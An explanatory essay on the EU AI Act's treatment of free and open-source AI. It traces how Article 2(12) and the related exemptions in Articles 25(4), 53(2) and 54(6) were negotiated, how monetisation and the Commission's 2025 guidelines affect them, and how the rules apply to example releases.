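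The duties on providers also limit what private users can do. A provider may have to filter requests, block prohibited images and close known ways around its safeguards. The safeguards for a system meant for making intimate images should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

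## Free and open-source AI

The open-source exclusion came from Parliament, while the Council's general approach expressly covered open-source software in its rules on general-purpose AI. In the final Act, Article 2(12) excludes free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of open general-purpose models from only some of their duties.

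### Open source in the Council's 2022 drafts

In May 2022 the French Presidency proposed duties for providers of general-purpose AI systems, which perform widely useful functions such as translation or image recognition. Its definition covered these systems however they were released, "including as open source software", and the Council kept those words in its general approach. If others might use such a system for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have had to meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements, even when the system was free to download. The provider could have avoided this by ruling out all high-risk uses in the instructions.

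Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued that August that the rules would deter people from publishing models. He said universities and volunteers could not bear the legal risk, so development would concentrate in large technology companies and outside researchers would have fewer models to inspect. GitHub, the code-hosting company, wanted the burden to fall on businesses that ship AI products instead of developers who publish components. In an unofficial paper in October 2022, the US government argued that risk-management duties could be very burdensome for providers of general-purpose AI, and sometimes impossible to meet. This objection applied equally to providers that kept their code secret.

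There is also a good case for covering open releases. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a free model needs to know the model's limits as much as a company that builds on a paid one. Spain's Presidency later made this argument for all foundation models, Parliament's term for general-purpose models. It wrote in a Council of the European Union note of 17 October 2023 that companies building on these models needed information from the developers to comply with the Act. With an open release, users can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy, and the developer cannot recall it.

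### Parliament's clause and Spain's first question

Parliament's June 2023 exclusion covered "AI components", the parts that other developers assemble into systems. Its draft recital 12c, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes, would have exempted developers of open components from any duties towards a provider that used them. But Parliament denied the exclusion to foundation models, even those released under an open licence.

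Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models (the numbers a model learns in training), wanted that restriction removed. *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (Kazeeva, 2026) describes the amendments Meta proposed in September 2023. The company argued that the restriction would discourage developers from releasing foundation models openly, and that these models should face requirements only if they met the high-risk threshold. It also asked for the exclusion to cover "similarly permissive licences", but the negotiators did not accept this request.

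Spain copied Parliament's clause into its draft agreement of 25 September but put the sentence on foundation models in square brackets, leaving it for later. In the same Council of the European Union note, Spain mentioned only the exception for high-risk systems in its question to the ambassadors in Coreper, not those for foundation models, bans and transparency duties. The October trilogue did not settle the matter.

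### The dispute over foundation models

Spain's October outline would have required every foundation model provider to document and evaluate its model and to inform companies building on it. It offered the open-source community only a forum for developing good practice. In mid-November, Mangin reported in *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* that Spain had proposed abolishing exemptions for models with freely available source code.

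By then Spain also faced opposition within the Council. Mangin reported that several member states, including France and Germany, opposed its plan for stricter rules on "high-impact" foundation models and wanted the Act to focus on the risks of AI systems. That month, France, Germany and Italy called in a joint paper for mandatory self-regulation of foundation models through codes of conduct.

These demands concerned all foundation models, so they would have helped companies that kept their model weights secret as well as Mistral, a French company that published model weights. Mangin reports no separate demand from France or Germany about open models. The three governments' campaign therefore explains the pressure to lighten the model rules, but it is weak evidence that any of them sought the open-source relief that followed.

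On 28 November Spain asked the ambassadors whether they could accept an exemption for open models without systemic risk and open systems that were not high-risk. The proposal went further than Parliament's position, which gave open foundation models no exemption, and reversed the position Mangin had reported two weeks earlier. The draft articles attached to the Council of the European Union note contained no open-source clause, so Spain was probably seeking room to negotiate before it had a text.

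The same draft set out two tests for systemic risk: training compute above 10^26 floating-point operations, and availability to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The second test suited companies that run models on their own platforms and know their customers, but a developer that publishes weights for download may have no register of users. Spain had already acknowledged in its October outline that systems distributed through a library still needed a method of counting users.

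The negotiators reached a compromise in December. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), citing a report by Euractiv, gives the compute threshold as 10^25 operations. The number of business users became one of the criteria the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for models, could use to designate a model as systemic. The tenfold cut from the November compute threshold mattered for open models such as Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta published in July 2024. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it, which is below the November threshold but above the final one.

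### From the December deal to the final text

Under the deal's first wording, the Regulation "shall not apply" to open models, except for the copyright policy, the training-data summary and the duties for systemic risk. Open Future, which had worked with open-source developers on proposals for the Act, criticised this wording in *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023). It thought the basic documentation duties were good practice for any well-run open project, and argued that waiving them would allow open models to be less transparent than proprietary ones and tempt companies to use open licences just to avoid paperwork. It asked the negotiators to keep the exemption for systems and drop it for models.

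They kept both, but the final Act treats models differently. Article 53(2) exempts providers of open models from two named duties, and the rest of the Act still applies to them. They must therefore still cooperate with the Commission. The December wording did not include this duty among its exceptions.

In December, the clause on systems withheld the exclusion from systems that "are" high-risk. The final Article 2(12) withholds it from systems placed on the market or put into service "as" high-risk systems. This ties the exception more closely to the purpose of a particular release, which helps developers whose general software someone else adapts for a sensitive use.

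### Components

The final exclusion is for systems, so Parliament's protection for components had to go in a separate provision, Article 25(4). This paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools and components, setting out the information and technical help it needs from them. It exempts suppliers who make tools, services, processes or components public under a free and open-source licence, except for general-purpose models.

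DATUREX's *Recital 89* reproduces the recital that explains the rule, and its text is close to Parliament's recital 12c. The recital also says that developers of open components should be encouraged to publish model cards and data sheets, which are short standard descriptions of a model or dataset. Publishing them is voluntary, and if a free component lacks adequate documentation, the company using it in a high-risk system has to test it, document it or choose another.

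### Relief for general-purpose models

Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties. Article 53(2) lifts two of them for open models:

- technical documentation for the authorities, including how the provider trained and tested the model and how much energy it used
- documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems

The provider must still meet the other two obligations, which are to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rightholders' opt-outs from text and data mining, and to publish a summary of the training content. According to Recital 104, these remain because publishing a model openly does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright.

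The relief applies only if the licence allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights and information on the architecture and usage. Recital 102 describes a free and open-source licence in similar terms and accepts conditions requiring credit or the same licence for later versions. Kazeeva points out that neither the articles nor the recitals make the relief conditional on providing the source code used for training or information about the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, requires both in its October 2024 definition of open-source AI, so a model can be open under the Act without meeting that definition.

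Kazeeva concludes that the relief has little practical value because a properly open model would have to disclose most of the same information anyway. This is persuasive for a project that meets the initiative's definition, but less persuasive for a company that publishes weights and a short technical description, since it avoids preparing a detailed account of its training and testing. Open Future's worry about incentives concerns this kind of company.

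Providers outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it, but Article 54(6) exempts providers of open models. European providers don't have this duty, so the exemption gives foreign companies no advantage over them. Kazeeva nevertheless sees it as a privilege for foreign companies and a result of lobbying by large American firms. The better objection is that the AI Office loses a local contact that holds the model's documents.

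None of the relief in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) applies to a model with systemic risk.

### The effect of charging money

In ordinary open-source practice, "free" refers to what people may do with the software, and developers may sell it, but the Act is stricter. The European Commission's *Recital 103* defines open-source components to include software, data and models, including general-purpose models. Under the rest of the recital, as DATUREX reproduces it, the open-source exceptions do not cover components that a developer provides for a price or otherwise monetises. Monetising includes selling technical support or other related services, including through a software platform, and using personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It does not include transactions between microenterprises, which in EU law are businesses with fewer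 than ten staff and a small turnover or balance sheet, and posting a component on an open repository does not in itself count as monetising.

This could disqualify companies that give away their software and sell support, which is a common business model. Article 2(12) does not mention money, so such a company could argue that the recital adds a condition to the article. The opposing argument is that the recital explains what "free and open-source" means in the articles, and a court is likely to give that argument some weight.

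### The Commission's 2025 guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, set out which model licences count as free and open-source. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, requires a separate commercial licence for certain uses, or restricts use once a company has more than a set number of users. Llama 3.1's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, so by the Commission's criteria it is not an open-source licence, although many people call the model open source.

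The guidelines allow a developer to restrict applications that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate. The Open Source Initiative's definition is stricter because it requires freedom to use a system for any purpose.

The Commission's guidelines also allow more monetisation than a literal reading of recital 103 would. A developer may offer optional paid services alongside a model that is fully usable without them. The developer loses the relief if users must buy support to use the model, or if the model is free for some uses and paid for others. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The guidelines cover the duties of model providers, so their interpretation of "open source" is only indirect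 guidance on Article 2(12).

### A library, a CV-screening tool and a large model

A code library for training neural networks is a tool for making AI systems and probably not an AI system itself, so volunteers who publish one do not need the exclusion in Article 2(12). If a bank uses the library in a credit-scoring system, the bank is responsible for the finished system, and under Article 25(4) the volunteers do not have to sign an agreement with the bank or answer its questions.

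By contrast, an open system that ranks job applicants is high-risk, because screening CVs is on the high-risk list. A software company that releases such a system free to win customers is placing it on the market, so it cannot rely on Article 2(12) and must meet a provider's full duties from December 2027. A student who posts the same code as a hobby probably does not place it on the market. An employer that runs the student's system under its own name would then probably count as the provider, like the hospital that uses a university's triage model.

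The third release is an open-weight model trained with more than 10^25 operations, so it is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer has all the duties of a proprietary competitor unless the developer can show that the model is an exception.

Some of these duties fit open-weight models poorly. Protecting the weights against theft matters before release but has little point once anyone can download them. Reducing risks becomes harder after release because the developer cannot update other people's copies or stop them from removing safeguards. The developer therefore has to do most of the work of reducing risks before release, and an evaluation that tests only the original safeguards would miss the risk that users remove them.

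Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider, and takes on these duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further, uses far less. A company that puts the adapted model into a CV-screening product would still be responsible for that product.

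### Enforcement and the 2026 bans

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model providers since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Restricting access is less effective against an open model, because an order to the provider does not remove copies people have already downloaded.

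Early enforcement news has been about safety incidents, not licences. Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* in October 2026, and the next month *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. A dispute over whether a licence is open would be the first real test of the guidelines' definition.

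For many open-source developers, the Digital Omnibus may matter sooner, because Article 2(12) does not protect a free image generator that falls under the ban on sexual deepfakes. It is difficult to decide what counts as a reasonable safeguard under that ban for downloadable software, because users can delete a filter from a local copy but not from a website. Removing such images from the training data is harder to undo, but it may not be enough if users can retrain the model.

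### How much Article 2(12) excludes

Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) concludes that the system exclusion "ultimately has little practical effect" because the three exceptions cover the systems that carry most of the Act's obligations. An open-source chatbot has transparency duties because it interacts with people, and an open-source image generator has them because it produces synthetic content. A spam filter falls outside the exceptions, but it would have few duties even without Article 2(12).

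Hobbyists mostly do not need the exclusion, because they do not place their systems on the market. Companies that monetise their systems do not qualify for it. Among developers, the exclusion mainly benefits businesses that release low-risk systems without earning money from them, perhaps to build their reputation or share the cost of maintenance, and it exempts them from the AI literacy duty.

Article 2(12) may also remove more substantial duties. Read literally, it exempts providers from documenting their assessment that an open-source system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, and from registering that system. Regulators have reason to resist this reading, because registration helps them find providers that have misclassified their systems.

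One reply to Orrick is that the exclusion also gives developers legal certainty. Someone who publishes a low-risk system can point to a single sentence instead of checking every chapter of the Act, and if the EU later adds duties for low-risk systems, the exclusion will cover those too unless lawmakers change it. But a developer must first work out whether the system is high-risk, whether Article 5 or 50 applies, and whether any income counts as monetisation. The exclusion therefore gives reasonable certainty to the developer of a spam filter but much less to a company that sells support for a chatbot. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists Article 2(12) beside Articles 25(4), 53(2) and 54(6). Articles 25(4) and 53(2) help most developers more, because they lift duties that would otherwise require real work.
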